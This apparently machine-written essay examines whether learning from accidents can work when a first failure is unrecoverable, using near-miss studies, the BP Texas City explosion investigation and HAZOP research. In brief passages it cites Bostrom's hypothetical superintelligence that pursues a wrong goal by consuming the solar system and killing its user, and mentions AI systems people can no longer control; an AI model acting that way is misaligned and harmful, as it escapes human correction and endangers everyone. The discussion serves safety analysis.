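# Can safety learning from accidents work when the first failure is unrecoverable?

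## What learning from accidents requires, and when a failure is unrecoverable

Incident-driven learning means making a system safer by investigating its incidents and removing their causes. Aviation, medicine and the chemical industry all rely on it. After an aircraft crash, for example, investigators work out the cause and recommend a change to the design or the procedures, which airlines and regulators then carry out. Some industries have standing bodies for this purpose, such as the US Chemical Safety Board. The method's obvious weakness is that it needs an incident to start from. This is tolerable when each accident does limited damage and many similar systems keep running afterwards, but much less so when the first serious accident might leave nobody able to use the lesson. Some people expect this of superintelligent AI, though others dispute it.

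An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or came close to causing it. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. A hazard is a state of the system, present before any incident, that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable. For example, a corroded pipe in a chemical plant is a hazard. If the pipe leaks flammable vapour and the wind carries the vapour away, the plant has had a near miss. If the vapour reaches a flame, the plant has had an accident.

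Organizations can learn much of what accidents would show them by studying near misses. *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) reports that similar sets of causes precede both, and that only the defences and recovery mechanisms in place determine which occurs. Near misses are also more common than accidents and cost less. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* notes that in hospitals they give early warning without harming the patient, although staff find them harder to understand and learn from than actual harm.

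### The cycle and its three conditions

Drupsteen and colleagues divide the learning process into eleven steps in four stages. In the first stage, people report the incident, register it, decide how deeply to look into it, find the facts and analyse them. In the second, they draw up recommendations, set priorities and write an action plan. In the third, they communicate the plan, find the resources and make the changes. In the fourth, they evaluate whether the changes were made and whether they worked. Each stage depends on the output of the one before it, so recommendations written without a proper investigation will be worse.

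For any of this to happen, three conditions have to hold:

- Someone survives who can act. This need not be anyone at the scene. A crash that kills everyone aboard still leaves a manufacturer, a regulator and other airlines.
- Evidence of the cause remains, in wreckage, records or memories.
- Future cases resemble the past one. A remedy for a cause that never comes back prevents nothing.

Some evidence suggests that the cycle works when the conditions hold. *Learning From Complexity*, a study of airlines, measured learning by falling accident and incident rates. Airlines whose earlier errors had a wide mix of causes later had fewer accidents, apparently because the variety led them to look beyond simple explanations such as pilot error. This benefited mainly specialist airlines, while generalist airlines learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology.

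Organisations also lose many lessons along the learning cycle, even when they have plenty of incidents to study. Drupsteen and colleagues surveyed Dutch safety professionals and analysed 303 complete responses from seven sectors. About 65% said their organisation investigated incidents well, 60% said it planned the response well, 51% said it carried the response out well, and 38% said it evaluated the result well. Multiplying the four figures gives just under 8%, and on that basis the researchers conclude that organisations use less than a tenth of what they could learn.

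That number may be too low, because the multiplication assumes that an organisation good at one stage is no likelier than others to be good at the next. If the same organisations do everything well, as many as 38% could complete the whole cycle. The figures are also the opinions of safety staff. Still, the weakness at the end of the cycle looks real. Respondents named evaluation as the bottleneck most often, and when the researchers studied three companies more closely, they found no case where anyone had checked whether a remedy prevented later incidents. Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) reviewed more than a decade of experience with methods for analysing accidents and judged that the approach had only partly fulfilled its promise.

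### A thousand plants, and one

Learning from accidents depends as much on having enough of them to study as on investigating them diligently. Suppose a thousand chemical plants of similar design each have a 0.5% chance of a serious accident in any year. The expected number of accidents is 1,000 × 0.005, or five a year. If the plants fail independently, the chance of a year with no accidents is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7%, so investigators will have new accidents to study almost every year. If they find and remove a common cause, the number of accidents should fall, and they can see within a few years whether it has.

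If a single system has the same 0.5% yearly chance of an accident, and its first accident ends the series, there are no earlier accidents to learn from. That first accident is 200 years away on average, and the probability that it has happened reaches 50% after about 139 years.

In the meantime, the clean record is weak evidence of how safe the system is. It has a 78% chance of getting through fifty years unharmed, compared with 97.5% for a system ten times safer, with a yearly chance of failure of 0.05%. Fifty quiet years are likely in both cases, so an operator who takes them as proof of the safer system is drawing far too strong a conclusion.

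Having more copies of a plant helps people learn from accidents only if each accident leaves the other copies standing and their owners able to change them. If an accident at any one of a thousand plants destroyed everything, the chance of losing everything in the first year would be 99.3%.

As industries get safer, they have fewer accidents to learn from. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) has noted that the better commercial aviation gets at preventing accidents and serious incidents, the less it has to learn from, if it learns mainly from undesired events. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations can learn more from limited experience. They can study a rare event in enough detail to draw many lessons from it, or they can simulate events they have not experienced. For a single system whose first failure is unrecoverable,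 the first method is limited to near misses, because it needs an event that somebody survived. Simulation needs no event, but it does need a model that fails in the ways the real system would, so someone has to know those ways beforehand.

### Unrecoverable failures and novel failures

People who doubt that accident investigation can cope with a new technology tend to confuse the worry that an accident will leave no survivors to learn from it with the worry that past accidents will be too unlike future ones to offer useful lessons.

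Learning from an accident requires that someone survives who can act on the lesson. A failure is unrecoverable when those who would have to learn from it can no longer correct the system, even if the cause is familiar. An asteroid large enough to destroy the human species illustrates this, though it is not a failure of anyone's machine. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) observes that people have experience of smaller meteor impacts, which helps them estimate the probability of the large one. Astronomers would understand the cause of such an impact, but they would not survive to prevent another.

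Whether a failure is unrecoverable depends on who has to learn from it. Bostrom classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by whether the victims can endure them. A fatal accident is terminal for the person who dies, but the industry can endure it and therefore learn from it. A failure can also be unrecoverable without killing everyone. Bostrom's terminal category includes victims left "irreversibly crippled", and survivors who have permanently lost the power to change a system cannot run the learning cycle either.

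A novel failure has different causes from earlier incidents, so earlier lessons did not cover it, but people may survive it without difficulty. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice. They ended up with a modified mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus did not affect humans, so the researchers could report their findings and others could take precautions. But Bostrom notes the suspicion that a similar alteration would make human smallpox deadlier, and he counts the quick publication of the work as part of the hazard.

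Accidents are usually only partly novel. In 1981 a switch failed in a state office building in Binghamton, New York, and the resulting fire spread toxic soot from a transformer's coolant through the building and into the streets. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) reviews the sociologist Lee Clarke's book about the accident. The danger was novel enough that experts could not define it precisely enough to guide the response, even though the building was fairly new and the state had up-to-date science to call on. But part of the accident came from failing to apply an old lesson. The state fire code already required builders to seal ventilation shafts near mechanical rooms, which would have kept the soot in one room, and New York had exempted itself from the code.

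Both problems can occur together. In Bostrom's example, the makers of a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people, mistakenly give it the wrong goal. When asked to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. No earlier accident would have shown the makers this particular mistake, and they would not survive to correct it.

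The distinction matters in practice because the defences differ. People can defend against a familiar but unrecoverable failure by studying milder versions of it. If a failure is novel but survivable, they can recover by drawing on money, people and alternatives kept in reserve. Neither defence works against a failure that is both novel and unrecoverable.

### Trial and error, or anticipation

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the underlying choice in the 1970s and 1980s, and he firmly favored trial and error. Wildavsky (1979) defended his earlier claim that refusing all risk is the riskiest course in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist* written after that year's accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. "Without error there is no learning", he wrote. First models are rarely reliable, and their makers remove the faults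 as they gain experience. A rule that permits no trial without a guarantee against error would stop nuclear power and, by his account, would have stopped the steam engine too.

Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means preventing harms. Resilience is the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they arise. He wanted a balance of the two, but he thought his contemporaries greatly underestimated the drawbacks of anticipation.

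He argues, roughly, that a society can make itself more fragile by trying to be careful. The possible harms are endless, though few have occurred. Proving that something will do no harm means ruling out one hypothetical after another, which is extremely expensive. Only large organisations can afford this, so innovation slows and society comes to depend on fewer kinds of technology under fewer managers. It also spends on prevention the resources it would have needed for recovery. Foreseen dangers become less likely, but an unforeseen one does more damage because the response is uniform, probably late and probably wrong.

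Nine years later, Wildavsky built this into a general theory in *Searching for Safety*. He grants that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In Short's summary, Wildavsky prefers anticipation only where people can predict what is coming and know what to do about it. If either is lacking, he recommends more resilience. He also proposes a "rule of sacrifice", under which the stability of the whole depends on letting its parts take risks, as when firms fail and the economy adapts.

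The rule shows that the theory assumes the whole will outlast the failure of any part, as the thousand plants do. A single system whose failure is unrecoverable has no parts it can afford to lose. Short raises a similar objection. He warns that damage to the biosphere may be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible and a preference for learning by error is of no use. He adds that Wildavsky relies too heavily on experience and neglects basic theory, whose absence may explain why predictions from experience so often fail.

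Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already allowed for something like this case in *The Prophylactic Presidency*. They write that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. So the dispute is more about how common such cases are, and how well anyone can anticipate, than about whether anticipation is needed in them.

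The prospects for that last point look poor. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, thought anticipation was fruitful for familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic, but difficult or even impossible for unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar technology whose failure would be unrecoverable therefore has the greatest need for anticipation but provides the least experience to base it on.

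Some organisations do seem to operate without large errors. In the mid-1980s, researchers at Berkeley began to study air traffic control, the grid operations of a Californian power company and two US Navy aircraft carriers. Society treats failure in these settings as unacceptable, and their performance was far better than expected. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, recounts that the group rejected the idea that trial and error is the best way to manage risk. This is a fair but limited challenge to Wildavsky, because all these organisations ran the same kinds of operation every day, which gave them constant practice in noticing and adjusting to small deviations.

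### What past failures does a practice draw on?

Bostrom defines existential risks as those that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. For these, he wrote in 2002, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He argues that seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience is unworkable, so people need the foresight to anticipate new types of threat and the willingness to pay for prevention in advance. He also points out that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. Existing institutions and habits of mind developed in response to disasters that have happened many times, so they may be poorly suited to these risks.

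This shows that people must anticipate but not how to do it, and Wildavsky's complaint about blind spots still applies. Bostrom in effect concedes this. His list of ways humanity might suddenly go extinct includes "something unforeseen", because he thinks it would be foolish to assume that anyone has already imagined all the significant risks.

Wildavsky wrote in his letter that anticipating risk depends on experience or theory, and that if experience is unsafe, only theory is left. This distinction helps sort the possible answers. Many practices are meant to find dangers before the first accident, and we can ask what past failures each one draws on, openly or tacitly. An accident investigation draws on them openly. A checklist may do so tacitly, if its items come from old accidents that its users have forgotten. A calculated probability may also do so, if somebody first had to count broken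 parts, and so may an engineer's sense that a design looks wrong.

A safety practice that depends on past failures may still help prevent an unrecoverable one, unless it can't begin until that failure has happened once. The past failures may have been small failures, component failures, or accidents in another industry, and people may have survived them all and learned something that carries over. How much carries over depends on how closely those failures resemble the unrecoverable one, which varies from case to case.

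## The US Chemical Safety Board: learning from accidents that have happened

The US Chemical Safety Board investigates chemical accidents and recommends ways to stop them happening again. Congress created it in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, and it started work in 1998. Its work is a fairly pure example of learning from accidents, and the conditions are good because there are many chemical plants, their accidents usually leave evidence and survivors, and the same causes recur. If accident investigation falls short here, it will probably do worse where failures are rare or new.

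### How the Board works

Federal law requires the Board to investigate accidental chemical releases that cause a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage, and to report the cause publicly. The president appoints its five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. The Board cannot write regulations or fine anyone. It can only issue recommendations to companies, trade associations, standards bodies, unions and regulators.

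The Board also has to choose which accidents to investigate. Since March 2020, plant owners have had to report every release that meets the legal thresholds, a requirement similar to those in some AI incident laws. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026), owners reported 120 incidents in the year to September 2025, and the Board opened six new investigations. It aims to investigate the accidents with the worst consequences, but its money and staff limit how many it can take on. At the end of that year, it had 42 employees, and only two of its five board seats were filled. Since January 2025, it has published short summaries of incidents it could not attend. The first three volumes cover 81 incidents, which together caused 14 deaths and over $3.5 billion in property damage.

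When the Board takes a case, its staff visit the site, interview witnesses, test equipment and draft a report, which the members vote on. The four investigations it finished in fiscal 2025 took between 365 and 465 days. Some earlier investigations took far longer, and the Board didn't clear a backlog going back to 2016 until December 2023. Each recommendation stays open while staff follow up with the recipient, and staff write a summary when its status changes.

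### Texas City, 23 March 2005

The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people, injured another 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. Investigators from the Chemical Safety Board arrived the next morning. They interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed over 30,000 documents. The board called the investigation the largest and most complex undertaking of its first nine years. In its final report of March 2007, it reconstructed the day almost minute by minute.

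Workers were restarting part of the refinery after a month of maintenance, including a 170-foot distillation tower that separated a flammable petroleum liquid into lighter and heavier products. The start-up procedure called for about 6.5 feet of liquid in the bottom of the tower. An instrument near the base showed operators the level, but only up to about nine feet. Staff had reported the instrument as faulty, and supervisors had put off the repair until after the start-up. The glass for checking the level by eye had been unreadable for years. On 22 March a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the alarms because there was no time, then initialled the checks as complete.

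That night the crew filled the tower to about 13 feet, beyond the instrument's range. One high-level alarm sounded, but a second, independent alarm failed. The crew then paused the start-up and left the day shift a single vague line in the logbook.

The day shift resumed at 9:51 a.m. The control board operator understood that the heavier product should not go to storage, so kept the tower's outlet valve shut. Liquid flowed in for over three hours while none flowed out. An experienced supervisor left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and nobody with similar knowledge took over. Throughout this time, the faulty instrument showed the level slowly falling, which the operator thought was normal as the tower warmed up.

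| Time | Level shown to operators | Actual level, as the Board later calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Just before one o'clock the operator got liquid flowing out of the tower, which briefly made things worse. The hot outflow passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The tower's contents expanded and approached boiling, so the level kept rising even though the total quantity had begun to fall.

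At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the outside of the tower. Its weight raised the pressure at the bottom of the pipe from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch, and three relief valves opened for six minutes. They released about 51,900 gallons towards a drum and stack that together could hold about 22,800. Some of the liquid drained into a sewer. Some shot out of the open top of the stack, evaporated as it fell and formed a flammable cloud, which exploded at 1:20. The most likely source of ignition was a diesel pickup idling about 25 feet from the drum.

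All 15 people killed were contractors in or near temporary trailers that BP had set up for maintenance work on a neighbouring unit. The closest trailer was 121 feet from the drum.

### The start-ups that nobody investigated

The refinery's computers had recorded 19 start-ups of this tower over five years, including the last. In 15 of them the liquid had risen above the instrument's range, and in eight it had stayed there for more than an hour. Only one of the 19 had kept both level and pressure within their limits. In two start-ups since the beginning of 2003, the pressure had exceeded the relief valves' settings, so vapour probably went up the same open stack. Managers had not treated any of the 18 earlier start-ups as abnormal or investigated them.

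The operators filled the tower so high because a low level could damage the furnace and stop the start-up, whereas too much liquid had never caused them any trouble. Experience had taught them that high levels were normal. A near miss teaches people about a danger only if somebody recognises it as a near miss. BP had software for reporting when equipment ran outside its limits, but nobody had switched on the reporting feature, and the software had no upper limit for the level in this tower.

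Other warnings were harder to overlook. Between 1994 and 2004 the stack had eight serious incidents, two of them fires. The Board wrote in its summary that neither BP nor Amoco, which owned the refinery until the two companies merged, had investigated them, but in its detailed chapter it counted three investigations. One incident, in February 1994, closely resembled the later accident. Another tower in the same unit filled up while a faulty instrument misled the operators, the relief valves opened, and a large amount of vapour came out of the stack but did not ignite. That July a similar sequence at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Britain ended in an explosion, and the British safety regulator later published the lessons for the industry, including BP.

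The refinery's owners also had several chances to replace the stack with a flare, which burns released gas safely:

- In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, cited a similar stack at the refinery as unsafe. It later withdrew the citation in a settlement.
- In 1993 Amoco planned to eliminate all such stacks but dropped the plan, which would have cost $400 million.
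- In 1997 Amoco replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment, against its own safety standards.
- In 2002 BP's engineers proposed a flare, and the company chose a cheaper option.

The unit's 1993 HAZOP, a structured search of the design for hazards, had not covered what would happen if this tower overfilled.

By early 2005 managers had in effect predicted the accident. The site's safety plan for that year warned that the refinery would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months." Yet in July 2004 the site had reported its best injury rate ever. That rate mostly reflects everyday injuries such as falls, so it can improve while the danger of an explosion grows.

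### What the Board recommended, and what changed

The Board issued its most urgent recommendations before it had finished its investigation. In August 2005 it urged BP's directors to commission an independent panel on safety at the company's US refineries. BP agreed, and in January 2007 the panel, led by former secretary of state James Baker, reported significant problems with process safety at all five refineries. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, rather than everyday injuries.

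In October 2005 the Board asked the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association that writes industry standards, for new guidelines to keep occupied trailers away from dangerous equipment, and the institute agreed. A year later the Board asked it to revise its guide to pressure relief systems so that it favoured flares over open stacks. The Board also asked OSHA to run a national programme on open stacks at refineries.

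On 20 March 2007 the Board approved the final report by five votes to none (Chemical Safety Board, 2007). The report made further recommendations to BP, the steelworkers' union, OSHA and industry bodies. The Board had found that OSHA focused on plants with high injury rates, carried out very few full process safety inspections, and had few inspectors trained to do them.

By then OSHA had fined BP $21 million for 301 violations, the largest penalty in the agency's history, and a settlement required the company to hire an outside expert to audit the refinery. That September, Kamalick (2007) reported in *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* that OSHA and the industry's trade groups had formed an alliance and were designing new process safety standards.

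The regime did produce changes, some of them quickly, but BP overfilled another tower within nine months of the Texas City accident. On 13 December 2005, during a start-up at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, a distillation tower filled with liquid while its outlet valve was closed. A newly installed level instrument had failed. Two pressure gauges could have warned the operators, but both were out of order. Flames shot out of two furnaces. The Board's final report on Texas City was more than a year away, but BP had published its own interim findings that May.

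### Hazards that were already in print

Before it investigated the Texas City accident, the Chemical Safety Board had already seen accidents recur after their lessons were known. Its *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) examines 167 serious US incidents between January 1980 and June 2001 in which a chemical reaction got out of control. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. Literature available to the industry had already documented the hazard in over 90% of the 167 incidents.

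OSHA's *CSB Study & Report* (2004), a training slide, makes the stronger claim that the information needed to prevent the incident was public in over 90% of cases. This goes a little beyond the Board's finding. A handbook may warn that two substances react violently without telling a plant manager how they could mix in that plant. Hindsight also makes the incidents look easier to prevent than they were, because it is much easier to look up a reaction that has already caused an accident than to pick it out beforehand from all the combinations a plant might produce. But the Board found that most of the companies surveyed did not generally use the handbooks and computer tools available for identifying such hazards. More than 60% of the incidents with any information about causes involved poor practices for identifying or evaluating hazards.

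Regulators were slow too. OSHA issued its process safety rule in 1992 in response to a series of disasters, above all the 1984 gas release at Bhopal in India. For reactive chemicals, OSHA borrowed a list of ratings that fire-safety experts had designed to help emergency crews. Those ratings are based mainly on how unstable a substance is by itself, but many accidents come from mixing substances or overheating them. Over half of the 167 incidents involved chemicals outside the federal safety rules, and only 10% involved chemicals with either of the two highest ratings.

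After an explosion killed five workers at a Napp Technologies plant in New Jersey in 1995, investigators from OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency recommended that the two agencies consider extending their safety rules to more reactive chemicals. Seven years later, neither agency had extended its rules. The Board then made 18 recommendations of its own. EHS Today's *Reactive Hazards* reports that about a year later the Board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said the Board was investigating six more reactive accidents, none in a process that the safety rules covered.

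Investigation was therefore not enough even for failures that repeat. Somebody had usually recorded the hazard, but learning failed later, when companies and regulators had to act on it. Drupsteen and colleagues found the same weakness in their survey of Dutch organisations. They also found a gap at the start of the process, because causes and lessons were recorded for only 20% of the incidents.

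The 90% figure is more encouraging for someone who must avoid even one accident. A company that had consulted the literature could have learned of the danger without having an accident of its own. Some of that knowledge came from other people's accidents, but some came from laboratory tests in which chemists heat a small sample and measure the energy it releases. Such a test involves a runaway reaction, but one small enough to do no harm.

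### Sixty-eight investigations compared

In *Process Safety Incidents*, Paul Baybutt (2016), of the safety consultancy Primatech, looked for patterns across 68 of the Board's completed investigations. OSHA's process safety rule applied in 28 of them, or 41%. The most common issue was non-routine work, such as start-ups and maintenance, which came up in 62% of the cases. Safeguards were an issue in 56%, operating procedures in 44% and previous incidents in 32%. The average accident involved five such issues, and one involved 13.

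These shortcomings were about as common in the 28 cases the rule covered, of which 64% had problems with non-routine work, 57% with safeguards and 43% with procedures. Baybutt concluded that companies cannot rely on complying with the regulations to protect them. He also found no reduction over time in the kinds of problem that occurred.

The figures do not show that the rule is useless, because Baybutt studied only plants that had accidents. If the rule prevented half of all accidents at the plants it covers, the remaining half could still look just like the ones in the study. Likewise, the flat trend covers only what goes wrong in the accidents the Board chooses to investigate, so the total number of accidents could be falling.

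Baybutt's harshest finding was that every hazard analysis the companies had done was deficient. This too partly reflects how the cases were selected, since an analysis that caught the problem might well have prevented the accident and kept the plant out of the sample. Still, the review offers little evidence that two decades of published investigations had corrected the industry's common weaknesses. Many of the problems it found were basic ones that the Board had described before.

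### Its record and its funding

By September 2025 the Board had issued 1,025 recommendations and closed 902 of them, or 88%. The Board presents this as a success, and the figure is often the closest available substitute for an adoption rate. But a closed recommendation is one the Board has stopped pursuing, and the recipient may not have carried it out as asked. The figure also weights all recommendations equally, so a company rewriting a training manual counts as much as a regulator extending a national rule.

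The Board's survival has been in doubt more than once. EHS Today reported that infighting and unfinished investigations nearly ended it in its early years. More recently, the Trump administration has tried to close it. Congress instead approved $14 million for fiscal 2026, which the American Society of Safety Professionals' *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026) describes as full funding, and the president signed the bill on 23 January 2026. The Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* again proposes $0. Funding for fiscal 2027 still seemed undecided on 12 November 2026, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was releasing funding bills for that year.

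The Board still criticises the administration that wants to close it. In May 2026, its two remaining members publicly opposed a plan to weaken federal rules on chemical disasters (Tabuchi, 2026, *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy*). Among other things, they wanted to keep mandatory audits at plants that have already had an accident.

### Lessons that outlive the accident

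The best argument for the Board is that its lessons can apply to accidents unlike the ones that produced them. Trailers at a safe distance will protect the people inside them even if the next refinery explosion has nothing to do with an overfilled tower. A flare will burn the gas from the relief valves whether an operator misread the level or, as in 1994, a pump became blocked. These remedies therefore offer some protection against failures that nobody has thought of yet.

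Lessons about management can apply even more widely. The Board modelled its Texas City inquiry on the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Those investigators had concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the loss as the piece of foam that damaged the wing. They warned that if investigators blame only a broken part and the person nearest to it, the remedies will be equally narrow. That warning also applied to an oil refinery, which has very little in common with a space shuttle. The Baker panel also found weaknesses at four other BP refineries, and BP could start correcting them without waiting for similar accidents there.

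I think this is a good argument, but broad lessons are easy to agree with, and it is much harder to check whether a company has taken them in than whether it has moved a trailer. In 2000 BP had a series of incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. The British regulator concluded that managers had not noticed deteriorating performance and stepped in early enough. BP's chief executive wrote in the company magazine that BP would learn from the incidents, but the Board found that Texas City had not.

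If a system's first serious failure would be unrecoverable, its developers would have to learn from other people's accidents. The managerial lessons carry over fairly well. The developers of an AI system could, for example, investigate every abnormal run, even when it does no harm, and not treat a good record on small mishaps as evidence about large ones. The physical lessons carry over less well. Moving the trailers works because all explosions hurt people through blast, fire and debris, which weaken with distance, and engineers knew this before they knew what would cause the next explosion. It is far less clear what would protect people from an AI system they could no longer control in the way that distance protects them from explosions.

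## HAZOP: searching a plant design for hazards before it runs

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a series of meetings in which engineers and operators go through a plant's drawings and ask how each part could depart from what its designers intended. They can do this before the plant is built, so they do not need an accident to start from. HAZOP is therefore an obvious candidate for systems whose first failure would be unrecoverable. It is less clear whether it works without any past failures, because the participants remember what went wrong at other plants.

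### Origins at ICI

The British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) developed HAZOP in the 1960s. A team of three met three days a week for four months to study the design of a new phenol plant, according to the Society of Chemical Industry's *Safety first* (2016). *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) dates that study to 1964 and traces the approach to method study, a technique for questioning each step of a job. ICI was scaling up its plants quickly at the time, and some worked badly. One took about three years to reach full capacity. ICI abandoned another, which made vinyl acetate, within six months of starting it up. ICI tried the full method on a boiler plant in 1968.

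Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at ICI, did much to make HAZOP known and published the first book about it. He did not invent it and credited others at the company, according to SaRS's *In Memory of Trevor Kletz*.

In June 1974 an explosion at the Nypro chemical plant at Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Staff had bypassed a cracked vessel with a temporary pipe without fully assessing the change, and the pipe leaked. Turney (2014) recalls in *Flixborough* that HAZOP was already well established within ICI by then. ICI's tutors first taught it to outsiders that year, and the first course, held shortly after the disaster, was full. The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, published a guide in 1977. The rest of the industry seems to have needed a disaster before adopting the method, although ICI had developed it without one.

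### How a study works

According to Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, a HAZOP team includes people who know the design, people who will run the plant, technical and safety specialists, and an experienced leader. The team works from up-to-date drawings and specifications.

The team first divides the plant into parts called nodes, such as a vessel or a length of pipe. For each node, it writes down the design intent, which is what that part should do and within what limits. It then picks the parameters that matter, such as flow, pressure or temperature, and combines each one with a short list of guide words. "No", "more" and "less" concern quantity. "Reverse" means the opposite of the intent, "as well as" means something extra, such as an impurity, and "other than" means a complete substitution, such as the wrong material. Other guide words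 cover steps that happen too early, too late or out of order. Each sensible combination, such as "more pressure", is a deviation for the team to discuss.

For each deviation, the team looks for realistic causes and works out the consequences. At this stage it ignores the protective equipment in the design, so that nobody dismisses a danger just because it has an alarm. The team then lists the existing safeguards, judges whether they are enough, and records any further action needed. It usually leaves others to work out the detailed remedy for a serious hazard. Crawley describes HAZOP as an audit and complains that project managers still treat it as a way of solving problems.

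### Cooling water for a reactor

Suppose a reactor holds ten tonnes of liquid. Operators feed in a second chemical, and the reaction gives off 500 kilowatts of heat. A pump sends cooling water from a tank to a jacket around the reactor, with a second pump on standby. A controller adjusts a valve in the water pipe to keep the reactor's temperature steady. The team takes the water supply as its node and writes down its intent, which is to deliver about six litres of water a second to the jacket whenever the feed is running. At that rate the water warms by about 20°C as it passes through.

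Part of the team's worksheet might look like this:

| Deviation | Possible causes | Consequence | Existing safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Pump failure, closed valve, burst pipe | Reactor overheats within minutes | High-temperature alarm, relief valve | Add a switch that stops the feed when water flow is low |
| Less flow | Deposits in the pipe, partly blocked filter | Spare cooling capacity disappears unnoticed | High-temperature alarm, relief valve | Add an alarm for when the control valve is almost fully open |
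| Reverse flow | Faulty check valve beside the standby pump | Water runs back to the tank and misses the reactor | High-temperature alarm, relief valve | Measure the flow at the jacket, and test the check valve regularly |

Without cooling, the reactor would warm by about 1.5°C a minute at first, assuming its contents take half as much heat to warm as water does. The reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, so the warming accelerates. Mocellin and colleagues use the same sequence as an example of cascading events, in which the loss of cooling water leads to a runaway reaction, then to excess pressure in the vessel and a release of chemicals. Stopping the feed helps only if little of the second chemical remains unreacted in the reactor. The drawings do not show how much there would be, so the team has to ask a chemist.

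With less flow, the danger takes longer to appear. At three litres a second, the water would have to warm by 40°C to carry away the same heat. But when deposits start to narrow the pipe, the controller opens the valve further. The temperature stays normal until the valve is fully open, and by then the system has no spare cooling capacity for a hot day. An alarm on the valve's position would warn operators earlier than one on temperature.

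Reverse flow is the least obvious of the three. A check valve should stop water from running backwards through the idle standby pump. If the valve sticks open, some of the water flows back through that pump instead of reaching the reactor. A flow meter beside the running pump would still show normal flow, so a low-flow switch connected to that meter would not stop the feed. The team has just proposed that switch as the remedy for no flow, and finds the flaw by considering reverse flow.

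### How much do teams find?

Researchers have seldom measured this. Suokas (1988) observed in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* that people often criticised such analyses as incomplete, but had no sound basis for doing so because there had been little scientific evaluation.

Jouko Suokas had already made one of the few attempts to evaluate HAZOP in a 1985 doctoral dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, which also evaluated a second method called work safety analysis. Analysts studied the same object independently, which showed how far their results agreed. Suokas also compared each method's findings with those of other methods and with information on actual accidents.

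*Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, reports three measures of how well HAZOP finds hazards. Reliability is the share of all the hazards found in an experiment that a single analyst or team found. It reached 100% in only one of three experiments, and fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted the events that could lead to an accident and the constant weaknesses that made one more likely. HAZOP found 89% of the hazards within its scope that any of the methods had found (coverage), and 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports (validity). Validity is probably the better guide to how much teams overlook, because a hazard that no analyst thought of cannot lower the coverage figure.

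A later study, Suokas and Pyy's *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (1988), relied on accidents alone. It used 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank to evaluate HAZOP and three other methods, which look for operators' errors, component failures and weaknesses in management. Suokas and Pyy judged that applying all four methods to the whole plant would have identified 55% of the contributing causes, including 66% of physical causes, 49% of human causes, and 33% of causes related to management and information. The hardest causes to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process, which also happened at Texas City.

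Hindsight may have raised these percentages, but they could also be too low because the sample, like Baybutt's, leaves out accidents that precautions had already prevented. The figures also don't show how well HAZOP would have done alone.

Caseley and colleagues took a different approach that did not require any accidents. They compared the hazard lists of two contractors that the UK Ministry of Defence had hired to develop competing designs for a piece of equipment on a military vehicle. Both contractors used HAZOP, along with checklists and their experience of similar projects. Halfway through, one had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, excluding those from some optional features that the ministry later dropped. Only 22 of the 56 hazards identified were on both lists. Excessive vibration was missing from one list and inadequate ventilation from the other. By the end the lists were much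 more alike, with 40 and 41 hazards, of which 35 were on both.

The researchers used a biologists' method for counting animals to estimate how many hazards both contractors had missed. If many of the animals in a second catch carry tags from the first, the population is probably not much larger than the number caught. The estimate is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of animals in both. For the contractors' final lists, this gives 40 × 41 ÷ 35, or about 47 hazards, compared with the 46 they had found between them. Each contractor alone had found 85% to 88% of the estimated total. The contractors agreed less on severity, giving the same rating to only 23 of the 35 hazards they both found.

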